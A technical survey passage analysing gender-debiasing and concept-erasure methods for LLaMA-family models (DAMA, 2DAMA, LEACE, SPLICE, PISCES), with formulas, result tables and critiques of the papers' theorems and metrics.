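*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) introduces DAMA, a method that finds and removes the directions linking the name of a profession to a gendered pronoun. A list of bad words can't identify gender stereotypes, because the words that express them, such as "he" and "she", are ordinary and often correct. The paper applies DAMA to the four models of the first LLaMA family, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. DAMA predates ProFS and GLOSS and edits the same matrices with the same formula, but it removes far more directions: 256 per layer in the smallest model, compared with at most 45 in the toxicity edits described above.

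### Measuring stereotype and fact separately

The prompts have the form "The lifeguard laughed because", so that a pronoun is a natural next word. The professions come from Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose annotators gave each word two scores between -1 (female) and 1 (male). The factual score $g_f$ measures gender that is part of the word's meaning (-0.8 for "nun", 1.0 for "waiter"), and the stereotype score $g_s$ measures gender that people only associate with the word (-0.9 for "nurse", 0.6 for "lifeguard").

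For each prompt, Limisiewicz and colleagues subtract the probability of "she" from that of "he". They then fit a linear regression across all prompts:

$$p(\text{he}) - p(\text{she}) \approx \alpha_s\, g_s + \alpha_f\, g_f + \alpha_0.$$

The coefficient $\alpha_s$ measures how strongly stereotypes affect the model's choice of pronoun, and $\alpha_f$ does the same for factual gender. The intercept $\alpha_0$ is the model's general preference for "he". A successful edit would bring $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_0$ to zero and leave $\alpha_f$ unchanged.

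In the unedited 7B model, $\alpha_s$ is 0.235, $\alpha_f$ is 0.320 and $\alpha_0$ is 0.072. For "lifeguard", the regression predicts a gap of 0.235 × 0.6 + 0.072 = 0.21 in favour of "he", while the gap in the published example is 0.15 (26% for "he" and 11% for "she"). For "nurse", it predicts a gap of 0.14 in favour of "she", while the published gap is 0.35. The regression explains about half of the variation between prompts, so the coefficients describe averages, and predictions for a single word can be far off.

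One weakness of the measure is that it subtracts probabilities instead of taking their ratio. If an edit halved the probability of both pronouns after every prompt, all three coefficients would also halve, even though the ratio of "he" to "she" would not change.

### Choosing the layers

To decide which layers to edit, Limisiewicz and colleagues used causal tracing, a procedure from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran each prompt normally and stored the output of every feed-forward block. Next they ran it with random noise added to the profession's embedding, which hid the profession from the model. Then they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the stored output of one block at one token. A block carries gender information if restoring its output brings back the gap between "he" and "she". They fitted the regression to the restored gaps to get separate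 stereotype and factual coefficients for each block.

In the 7B model, layers 0–5 stood out at the profession and layers 18–25 at the last token of the prompt. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited roughly the second group because it seemed to carry less factual gender information and because they expected edits there to generalise better to new professions. They left out the final layers, which slightly counteracted the bias.

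Two later studies attribute more of the bias to the early layers. *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) traced GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and found the largest feed-forward effects in the bottom layers, at the last token of the occupation. *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) replaced activity in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with activity from another prompt. Doing this in the first six or so layers often reversed the preferred gender, mostly through the feed-forward blocks. The stereotype probably enters the residual stream early, at the occupation, and the later blocks, which are the only ones DAMA edits, act on it when the model is about to choose a pronoun.

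The reason for preferring the later layers is also doubtful. The poster that Limisiewicz and colleagues presented with the paper in 2024 lists among its findings that the same layers store both stereotypical and factual gender.

### From professions to a projection

DAMA treats a feed-forward block as a memory that maps inputs to outputs, and looks for the part of the output that leads to a gendered pronoun. In each edited layer, it does the following:

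1. Run the training prompts and record the block's hidden activity at the last token. Multiplying this activity by *W* gives the block's actual outputs.
2. For each prompt *X* and each pronoun *o* ("he", "she" and "they"), use gradient descent to find the output vector *z* that would make the model predict that pronoun. The search minimises

$$-\log p_z(o \mid X) + \lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_2 \|z\|^2,$$

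where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much *z* changes the model's predictions on neutral prompts. The last term keeps *z* short.

3. Subtract the average of a prompt's three vectors from each of them, which leaves only the differences between the pronouns. These are the targets.
4. Use partial least squares to find the directions that best link the outputs to the targets, and keep the first *k*.
5. Multiply *W* by *I* - *P*, where *P* projects onto these directions, and repeat the procedure in the next layer with the edited model.

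Unlike the singular value decomposition in ProFS, partial least squares compares two sets of data. It looks for directions in one set that vary together with directions in the other, so a large variation in the outputs counts for little if it has nothing to do with the pronoun. The resulting directions need not be perpendicular. If they are the columns of a matrix *B*, the projector is

$$P = B\,(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top,$$

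which equals $VV^\top$ for any set of perpendicular unit vectors *V* spanning the same subspace.

The released code is a better starting point for reimplementing DAMA than the published formula for step 4, which can't work as printed. The formula pairs each prompt's output with all three of its targets. These targets sum to zero after step 3, so their contributions to the covariance cancel and partial least squares can't find a direction.

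The number of directions grows faster than the models do.

| Model | Layers edited | Directions removed per layer | Share of the model's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 21–29 of 32 | 256 | 6% |
| LLaMA 13B | 26–36 of 40 | 512 | 10% |
| LLaMA 30B | 39–55 of 60 | 1,024 | 15% |
| LLaMA 65B | 52–71 of 80 | 2,048 | 25% |

Three targets that sum to zero span at most two dimensions, so two directions would be enough if the pronouns differed in the same way after every prompt. The other 254 must come from differences between prompts, and some of them may well carry non-gender information about the professions.

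### The theorem and its assumption

Limisiewicz and colleagues support the edit with a theorem. Let the columns of *A* be the hidden activity for *n* inputs, and let the columns of *Y* be the outputs that the block ought to produce for them. The problem is to find the matrix *M* that comes closest to these outputs without writing to the removed subspace:

$$\min_M \|MA - Y\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad PMA = 0.$$

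The solution is

$$M^* = (I - P)\,YA^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}.$$

The proof uses the Pythagorean theorem, as did the earlier proof that $(I-P)W$ is the closest matrix to *W*. The part of *Y* inside the subspace adds the same error for every *M* that satisfies the constraint, which leaves an ordinary least-squares problem with $(I-P)Y$ as the target. Its solution, $M^*$, also satisfies the constraint.

Without the constraint, the best matrix would be $YA^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}$. If the trained $W$ is already that matrix, then $M^* = (I-P)W$, which is DAMA's edit. Limisiewicz and colleagues assume it is, on the grounds that gradient descent optimised the weights. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* made the same assumption a year earlier, introducing it with "suppose" and noting that the inputs and outputs stored in pre-training are unknown.

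This is doubtful because pre-training minimises the whole network's error in predicting the next token and does not specify a correct output *Y* for an individual block. Gradient descent also produces a different kind of matrix from least squares. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a proof that a linear layer trained by gradient descent equals its initial weights plus a sum of terms, each of which pairs one training input with the error signal it produced. That sum lacks the factor $(AA^\top)^{-1}$, which in least squares corrects for inputs that resemble one another.

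The formula is undefined on DAMA's own prompts because there are fewer prompts than hidden units. A follow-up paper, *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025), puts 219 professions into 11 templates, which makes 2,409 prompts. LLaMA 7B has 11,008 hidden units per block, the default width in the LLaMA settings of the software library EasyDeL. A matrix $AA^\top$ of that size built from 2,409 inputs has no inverse, so many different matrices fit the targets equally well.

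A weaker version of the theorem needs no assumption about training. If *Y* is the original block's output, the theorem reduces to the projection's minimal-change guarantee, which holds for any matrix and any subspace. That guarantee doesn't support the paper's claim that the edit leaves the block's other correlations unaffected, because the projection also removes anything else the block writes in the subspace.

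### Results on four sizes of LLaMA

The test set contains every profession with a clear factual gender and a fifth of the others. The data used to fit DAMA included the same sentence templates but none of these words. Each cell below gives the values before and after the edit. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are sets of multiple-choice science questions from school tests.

| Model | Stereotype coefficient | Factual coefficient | Perplexity | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
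|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 → -0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 26.1 → 28.9 | 69.1 → 68.3 | 42.2 → 41.8 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 19.8 → 21.0 | 70.6 → 70.3 | 44.9 → 44.7 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 20.5 → 19.6 | 72.9 → 71.6 | 47.4 → 45.2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 19.5 → 20.1 | 73.9 → 67.7 | 44.5 → 40.5 |

After the edit, stereotypes no longer influenced the 7B model's output on these prompts. Five runs with different random seeds gave almost the same coefficients, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The edit was much less effective in the larger models, and in the 65B model it removed only a quarter of the stereotype coefficient.

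The 65B model also shows that perplexity can understate the damage from an edit. Its perplexity rose by only 3%, but it answered about 150 fewer of the 2,376 ARC-Easy questions correctly, far more than chance would explain. Limisiewicz and colleagues' claim that the edit does not harm the performance of the larger models is roughly true at 13B but not at 65B.

Tests with other kinds of sentences showed a smaller reduction in bias. StereoSet measures how often a model gives a stereotypical completion a higher probability than an anti-stereotypical one, so an unbiased model would score 50%. The 7B model's score fell only from 71.9% to 69.3%, even though its stereotype coefficient had fallen to zero. The larger models improved by similar amounts.

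WinoBias tests whether a model can identify which of two people a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse notified the patient that his shift would be ending in an hour." Half the sentences fit a gender stereotype and half contradict it. DAMA narrowed the accuracy gap between the two halves in every model, including from 40.3 to 31.5 points at 7B and from 36.0 to 26.7 at 30B. Overall accuracy also fell, and Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that the models had been using stereotypes to get some of the answers right.

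That explanation is incomplete, because a model that merely stopped relying on stereotypes should get better at the sentences that contradict them. Accuracy on each half of the sentences can be calculated from the overall accuracy and the gap. In the 30B model, it fell from 89% to 77% on the stereotypical sentences and from 53% to 50% on the others. The 13B model also got worse on both halves, so in these two models the gap narrowed only because accuracy fell more on the stereotypical sentences. The 7B and 65B models did improve on the sentences that contradict the stereotype, by two to three points.

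### Comparison with MEMIT and LoRA

Limisiewicz and colleagues compared DAMA with two other ways of changing the same nine matrices in the 7B model. MEMIT, the method from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes chosen associations into the weights. LoRA, a common training method, adds a small trainable matrix to each large one. For both methods, the target output was a randomly chosen pronoun after each stereotypical prompt.

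| LLaMA 7B | Stereotype coefficient | Factual coefficient | Perplexity | StereoSet (%) | ARC-Easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.235 | 0.320 | 26.1 | 71.9 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 0.209 | 0.282 | 26.1 | 72.0 | 68.9 |
| LoRA | 0.144 | 0.261 | 51.1 | 62.9 | 66.5 |
| DAMA | -0.005 | 0.038 | 28.9 | 69.3 | 68.3 |

MEMIT changed very little, presumably because it alters specific associations and the test uses professions it hadn't edited. LoRA roughly doubled perplexity, which would rule it out for most purposes, but it was the most selective of the three, cutting the stereotype coefficient by 39% and the factual one by only 18%. In the 13B model, DAMA cut the stereotype coefficient by a similar amount (45%) and the factual one by 37%. The LoRA result comes from a single configuration, so gentler training might have preserved more fluency.

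### Why factual gender disappears too

Limisiewicz and colleagues kept words such as "waitress" out of the training prompts to protect factual gender, but the factual coefficient still fell more than the stereotype coefficient at every model size. The two drops were close at 13B (0.122 for stereotype and 0.129 for factual), 30B (0.160 and 0.171) and 65B (0.064 and 0.065), and further apart at 7B (0.240 and 0.282).

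Leaving words out of the training data can't protect them, because the projection applies to every input. Suppose a block writes -0.9 along a gender direction for "nurse", which reflects a stereotype, and -0.8 for "nun", which reflects a fact. The projection sets both values to zero because they lie along the same direction. The factual gender survives only if the model also represents it along another direction that the edit leaves unchanged.

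In one published example of this loss, the original 7B model gave "he" a probability of 54% after "The boy stayed up because". The edited model gave it 9%, and its most likely next word was "of". It mostly continued the sentence without a pronoun, and there is no sign that "she" replaced "he", since "she" was not among the five most likely words. Pronouns also became less likely after the stereotyped prompt "The nurse laughed because", where the combined probability of "he" and "she" fell from 43% to 10%. Some of the fall in both coefficients therefore reflects fewer pronouns overall. But the edit also changed the balance between pronouns, since "she" had been about ten times as likely as "he" after "nurse" and the two became equally likely.

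In their model card, *DAMA*, Limisiewicz and colleagues describe the edited models as better suited than the originals to sensitive areas such as hiring and social services, but warn that some bias remains. The card doesn't mention the loss of factual gender, though its results table shows this loss.

The problem also occurs in later Llama models. When Limisiewicz and colleagues reran DAMA in 2025, the factual coefficient fell from 0.311 to 0.205 in Llama 2 7B and from 0.333 to 0.090 in Llama 3 8B, again by slightly more than the stereotype coefficient. In Llama 3, the general preference for "he" also grew, from 0.082 to 0.144. The researchers have since modified the method to exempt directions that mainly carry factual gender.

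The same overlap affects other ways of editing a model. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B that produce gendered answers. In Llama, the connections needed to guess a gender from a stereotype were also sufficient to infer it from a pronoun. Switching off the 50 hidden units most responsible for stereotyped answers lowered the average probability of the stereotyped answer from 68% to 47%, but it also lowered the probability of the correct answer to factual questions from 91% to 80%. On a benchmark made up only of stereotypes, this would have looked like an improvement.

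Removing a stereotype could also make a model worse at using the pronoun that a text has already given someone. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models texts in which, for example, a technician is "they" in the first sentence, and tested which pronoun the models later used for the technician. To find subspaces that control this choice, they swapped the contents of a subspace between two prompts. The subspace that carried the stereotype and the one that tied the technician to the stated pronoun behaved similarly in these tests, which suggests that they overlap, whereas the one for repeating the most recent pronoun was distinct. The evidence for overlap is rough, since in Llama 3.1 8B the swaps produced the expected pronoun only 55–65% of the time. DAMA's own prompts couldn't reveal such damage, because they contain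 no earlier pronoun for the model to follow.

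## Erasing one concept while protecting another

DAMA loses factual gender because an orthogonal projection deletes everything that a block writes in the chosen subspace. This is the smallest change to the weights that stops a block from writing along a direction at all. But to erase a stereotype, the block only has to write an amount along that direction that doesn't vary with the stereotype. Under this looser requirement, an oblique projection, which moves outputs onto the remaining subspace at an angle other than 90 degrees, can change the block's outputs less.

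### LEACE: the smallest change to the vectors

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest change that meets the looser requirement. Let *x* be a vector inside a model, *z* a label (1 for toxic text and -1 for harmless text, say) and *r*(*x*) the edited vector. LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, minimises the average squared distance between *r*(*x*) and *x*, subject to

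$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(x), z) = 0.$$

This constraint holds exactly when toxic and harmless texts have the same average vector after the edit. Any linear classifier then gives both groups the same average score. Under any convex loss, such as the logistic loss, replacing all its scores with that average never increases the expected loss, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that the group averages must be equal if no linear classifier beats a constant guess.

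The solution is

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\,Q\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of *x* and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ "whitens" the data, which gives every direction the same variance and removes the correlations between coordinates. *Q* is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariance with the concept, $\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from *x*.

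For a concept with two values, this simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{q \cdot (x-\mu)}{q \cdot s}\,s, \qquad s = \mathrm{Cov}(x,z), \quad q = \Sigma^{-1}s.$$

LEACE subtracts a multiple of *s*, the direction from the harmless average to the toxic one. The multiple depends on *q*, the direction that best predicts the label in a linear regression. If *q* were equal to *s*, the formula would be the ordinary orthogonal projection of centred data. The two methods agree if *s* is a principal axis of the data.

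An example from the LEACE paper, with labels added here, shows the difference. The first coordinate is 1 for casual text and -1 for formal text. The second coordinate is the sum of the first and the toxicity label. All four combinations of formality and toxicity are equally common.

| Text | Original vector | Orthogonal projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, toxic | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
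| Casual, harmless | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Formal, toxic | (-1, 0) | (-1, 0) | (-1, -1) |
| Formal, harmless | (-1, -2) | (-1, 0) | (-1, -1) |
| Average squared change | | 2 | 1 |

Here *s* = (0, 1) and *q* = (-1, 1), so LEACE subtracts the difference between the two coordinates from the second one. Both edits make toxic and harmless texts indistinguishable. The orthogonal projection also deletes the second coordinate's information about casualness, while LEACE keeps it and changes the vectors half as much.

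LEACE makes the smaller change, but that doesn't always make it safer. It raises the second coordinate of the casual, harmless text from 0 to 1. If later layers use that coordinate as a score for swear words, the edited model becomes more likely to swear in such text. An orthogonal projection sets the coordinate to zero for every input, whereas LEACE only makes it uncorrelated with toxicity across the data used for fitting.

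Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of seven language models, using either LEACE or SAL, an orthogonal projection that gives the same guarantee. LLaMA 7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL. LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models, and deleting random subspaces of the same size did almost none. Grammatical writing depends on parts of speech, so these figures overstate the damage from erasing a narrower concept.

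Oblique projections can also lengthen vectors, which orthogonal ones never do. In early runs, LEACE made the vectors in some layers grow until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues solved this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection whenever LEACE would increase the total variance. The blend still removes the covariance, because any weighted average of two edits that remove it does too.

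### Folding LEACE into the output matrix

LEACE edits vectors at run time, but for a feed-forward block the same edit can go into the weights. Let $O = \Sigma^{1/2}Q\Sigma^{-1/2}$, computed from the block's outputs. Substituting *x* = *Wa* gives

$$r(Wa) = (I - O)\,Wa + O\mu,$$

so the edited matrix is $(I-O)W$, and the block needs a constant bias of $O\mu$. The derivation works for any *W*.

Limisiewicz and colleagues (2025) obtain the same matrix by assuming that training made *W* a least-squares solution, which was already doubtful in DAMA. They also assume that all the vectors have mean zero, so their formula has no bias. Leaving out the bias shifts the block's average output by $-O\mu$ but doesn't restore any covariance with the concept.

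The first new method, DAMA-LEACE, replaces the partial least squares step in DAMA with LEACE. The developer no longer has to choose how many directions to remove, because the covariance determines the number. That number can be large, since the concept signal is a vector as wide as the residual stream, apparently made from DAMA's target outputs.

### 2DAMA and its theorem

The second method, 2DAMA, is designed to preserve information about factual gender. It fits the stereotype signal $z_b$ on prompts about professions and the factual signal $z_f$ on the same prompts with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". Limisiewicz and colleagues support it with a theorem that, under two conditions, erasing $z_b$ with LEACE leaves the covariance between *x* and $z_f$ unchanged.

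1. Given *x*, the two signals are independent.
2. They are correlated with *x* through subspaces at right angles to each other.

The theorem is false as stated, because the second condition must hold after whitening. The proof treats the whitening matrix as a rotation, which would preserve right angles, but whitening also stretches the data.

The earlier example is a counterexample to the theorem. Let friendliness be casualness minus toxicity. Its covariance with *x* is (1, 0), which is orthogonal to toxicity's (0, 1), so the second condition holds. The first also holds because *x* determines both labels. But LEACE changes the covariance with friendliness from (1, 0) to (1, 1), while the orthogonal projection leaves it unchanged. The theorem holds if the second condition is corrected, and it then doesn't need the first.

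Neither version describes real models well, because stereotypical and factual gender influence the same pronouns and share directions. Limisiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are unlikely to hold. 2DAMA therefore replaces the guarantee with a threshold. It applies singular value decomposition to the whitened covariances with both signals, then measures how strongly each resulting direction varies with the stereotype ($S_i$) and factual gender ($F_i$).

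The main text of the paper gives the threshold rule backwards. It calls for deleting directions whose correlation with factual gender is *t* times higher than their correlation with the stereotype. At the chosen setting, *t* = 0.05, this would delete nearly every direction that carries factual gender and keep the purest stereotype directions. A figure caption instead describes keeping a direction if its stereotype covariance is below the threshold, so the rule should be to delete direction *i* if

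$$S_i > t\,F_i.$$

The results and the appendix both fit this version. In Llama 2 13B, the edit erased about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype but only 54–69% of the covariance with factual gender, depending on the layer. According to the appendix, a higher *t* protects factual gender more strongly and removes less of the stereotype. With *t* = 0.05, the edit keeps a direction only if its stereotype covariance is at most a twentieth of its factual covariance.

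Only 12 to 22 directions per layer passed that test and were spared. The edit deleted 587 on average, more than the 512 that DAMA removes from a model of this size. Sparing so few directions can still protect much of the factual gender information, because it is concentrated in a few strong directions while the stereotype is spread thinly over hundreds.

### How well 2DAMA protects factual gender

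The table below uses DAMA's regression coefficients for stereotypes, factual gender and the general preference for "he". It also corrects the labels of the paper's two ARC columns, which seem to be swapped, since the scores under "challenge" are much higher than those under "easy".

| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Factual | Preference for "he" | Perplexity | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
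| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.234 | 0.311 | 0.090 | 21.28 | 70.2 | 42.5 |
| | DAMA | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.032 | 21.51 | 69.8 | 42.8 |
| | DAMA-LEACE | 0.118 | 0.171 | 0.028 | 23.81 | 68.3 | 41.2 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 0.042 | 23.66 | 67.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 | 0.097 | 19.68 | 72.6 | 46.8 |
| | DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 | 0.030 | 18.94 | 71.6 | 45.0 |
| | DAMA-LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 0.026 | 19.67 | 71.3 | 46.4 |
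| | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 0.023 | 19.90 | 71.2 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.082 | – | 67.1 | 39.9 |
| | DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 | 0.144 | – | 64.6 | 38.1 |
| | DAMA-LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 0.082 | – | 63.0 | 39.8 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 0.051 | – | 63.5 | 37.9 |

In Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA kept 64% of the factual coefficient, compared with 50% for DAMA, but it also left more of the stereotype (49% compared with 41%). Any weaker edit would keep more of both, so these figures alone don't show that 2DAMA is better than a weaker DAMA-LEACE edit. If a partial DAMA-LEACE edit moved both coefficients in a straight line between their unedited and edited values, the factual coefficient at 2DAMA's stereotype level would be 0.182 in Llama 2 13B, 0.183 in Llama 2 7B and 0.212 in Llama 3 8B. The actual values for 2DAMA are 0.206, 0.187 and 0.209. By this rough comparison, sparing directions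 clearly helped only in Llama 2 13B.

The oblique edits didn't preserve general ability better either. In Llama 2 7B, 2DAMA raised perplexity by 11% and DAMA by only 1%, although 2DAMA also removed more of the stereotype. One likely reason is that LEACE minimises the change on the fitting prompts, which are all short sentences about people, but doesn't guarantee the same for Wikipedia articles. The 2,695 fitting prompts are also too few to determine a covariance matrix for vectors with 4,096 or 5,120 coordinates.

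Llama 3 8B lost about four points on ARC-Easy under both oblique edits, possibly because the researchers edited too many layers. They did not report its perplexity because its vocabulary differs from Llama 2's. Perplexity can't be compared between the two families for that reason, but they could still have compared Llama 3 before and after editing.

Translation is a harder test because German and Czech mark gender on many more words than English. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R 13B, a translation model based on Llama 2, and tested it on WinoMT, a set of English sentences about people in various professions. The stereotype gap is how much better the model translates gender when it fits a stereotype than when it contradicts one. The male–female gap is how much better it translates gender for men than for women.

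| Translation from English | Edit | Quality (COMET) | Stereotype gap | Male–female gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | None | 86.7 | 30.5 | 3.7 |
| | DAMA-LEACE | 85.3 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| | 2DAMA, *t* = 0.05 | 85.1 | 22.6 | 3.3 |
| | 2DAMA, *t* = 1 | 85.4 | 22.1 | -10.1 |
| Czech | None | 89.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| | DAMA-LEACE | 88.6 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| | 2DAMA, *t* = 0.05 | 88.5 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| | 2DAMA, *t* = 1 | 88.8 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

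The case for protecting factual gender is stronger in translation. DAMA-LEACE narrowed the stereotype gap but made the model much worse at translating women's gender than men's, and 2DAMA reduced or avoided this side effect. No single threshold worked best for both Czech and German. With *t* = 1, the male–female gap in Czech fell to 7.2, still more than three times its original size, while in German the model became ten points better for women than for men. Translation into English barely changed.

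The stereotype also seems to be partly shared between languages. An edit fitted on German prompts reduced the stereotype gap in Czech from 26.3 to 15.1, slightly more than an edit fitted on Czech prompts did. The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper reports a gap of 22.6 in one table and 14.4 in another for what appears to be the same German edit.

### Making protection a constraint

2DAMA decides direction by direction what to keep. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, instead make protection a condition of the edit. Their method, SPLICE (later papers call it SPLINCE), takes a concept *z* to erase and a label *y* to protect. It finds the matrix *M* that changes the vectors least, subject to

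$$M\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,z) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad M\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = \mathrm{Cov}(x,y).$$

For centred data, the solution is

$$M = \Sigma^{1/2}\,B\,(A^\top B)^{-1}A^\top\,\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

The columns of *A* are an orthonormal basis for all whitened directions orthogonal to the concept's covariance. The columns of *B* span the whitened covariance with *y*, together with every direction orthogonal to both covariances. A solution exists as long as the two whitened covariances have no direction in common, even if they are not orthogonal to each other.

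In the earlier example, protecting friendliness requires *M* to delete (0, 1) and preserve (1, 0), which gives the orthogonal projection. Protecting casualness, whose covariance is (1, 1), gives LEACE. The best edit therefore depends on what a developer wants to keep. Protecting friendliness raises the average squared change from 1 to 2, because SPLICE preserves the protected covariance even when that requires a larger change.

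The choice among these methods makes no difference if someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Holstege and colleagues prove that every projection that deletes the same directions then leads to the same predictions. In the example, the orthogonal projection turns each vector into $(x_1, 0)$ and LEACE turns it into $(x_1, x_1)$. Both contain the same information, and a new classifier can adjust its weights to suit either.

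The choice of method can matter if the classifier uses regularisation, or if the parts of the model that read the edited vectors aren't retrained. The second condition applies to weight edits in language models, since the later layers stay as they were. In an experiment on predicting 28 professions from biographies, accuracy with the original classifier was 78.4% after SAL and 81.1% after both LEACE and SPLICE. After retraining, all three scored between 81.5% and 81.6%, even though the new classifiers used regularisation. Holstege and colleagues suggest that gender and profession may have been too weakly linked in these data for the methods to differ.

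SPLICE's advantage is larger when the concept and the protected label are closely linked. In a version of the biographies where 90% of the professors were men and 90% of the others were women, erasing gender with LEACE left only 7% of the squared covariance with "professor", and SAL left 0.1%. SPLICE preserved all of it by design.

Holstege and colleagues also tried to remove stereotypes from Llama models while preserving factual gender, by projecting the last layer's vectors at run time. They measured the odds of "he" over "she", rather than the difference in probabilities used for DAMA. Each number below is the factor by which those odds change when a profession's stereotype or factual score rises by one, so 1 means no effect.

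| Model | Stereotype: original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE | Factual: original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed the stereotype's effect and slightly reversed it. SAL, the orthogonal method, lost the most information about factual gender in every model, and SPLICE kept the most. This is the clearest evidence that an oblique projection can separate the stereotype from factual gender.

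But with SPLICE, the factual effect rose by more than half in both Llama 2 models and fell by 29% in Llama 3.1. Preserving a covariance doesn't preserve behaviour if stereotype and factual scores are correlated in the fitting data. Some of the original covariance with factual gender then comes from the stereotype, so once the stereotype is removed, the factual effect must grow to keep the covariance the same.

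The overshoot became extreme when Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, and the factual factor reached 78. On WinoBias, the test of which person a pronoun refers to, applying SPLICE to the last layer improved accuracy more than the other methods did in two of the three models. Accuracy with SPLICE fell as they edited more layers. They didn't measure perplexity, so the effect on fluency is unknown.

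There is also a limit that no choice of projection can avoid. Suppose an edit makes the average vector the same for men and women within each profession: $m_1$ for professors and $m_0$ for everyone else. If a share $\pi_1$ of the men and $\pi_0$ of the women are professors, the overall averages for men and women still differ by

$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

This difference is zero only if professors are equally common among men and women, or if the vectors no longer distinguish professors from others on average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when gender and profession are associated, an edit that hides gender overall must either lose the linear signal for profession or leave gender detectable among people with the same profession. SPLICE keeps the profession signal, so it must leave gender detectable among people with the same profession.

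He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each task group instead. On chest X-rays, where they erased information about whether a chest tube was present and protected the diagnosis, this version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost. They tested only image models, but the same algebra applies to text.

### PISCES: splitting value vectors into finer features

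A different way to protect related concepts is to find a more precise target. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, aim to make a model forget a subject such as golf or Harry Potter without affecting similar subjects. Their method, PISCES, uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs of feed-forward blocks. Those outputs are weighted sums of value vectors, so the researchers apply the autoencoder directly to the value vectors:

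1. Read each feature's direction through the output embeddings, and select features whose most promoted or most suppressed words relate to the subject. A person checks the selection.
2. Use the autoencoder to split every value vector into features, and choose the vectors in which a selected feature is strong compared with its maximum.
3. In those vectors, set the selected feature to a negative multiple of its maximum, allowing for whether the hidden unit is usually positive or negative on texts about the subject.
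4. Rebuild the value vectors from the changed features and put them back into *W*.

PISCES doesn't use a projection. It leaves most value vectors unchanged, because rebuilding a vector introduces small errors that would add up across a whole layer. The unchanged vectors can still contribute a little of the subject, which may be why PISCES reverses the feature in the others instead of just deleting it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried reversals of between 4 and 50 times the feature's maximum.

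The researchers compared PISCES with ELM and RMU, two methods that erase knowledge through training, on 11 subjects and two instruction-tuned models. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge. For the last column, they trained the edited models on texts about the erased subject that didn't contain the answers to the test questions.

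| Model | Method | Erased subject | Similar subjects | MMLU | Erased subject after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

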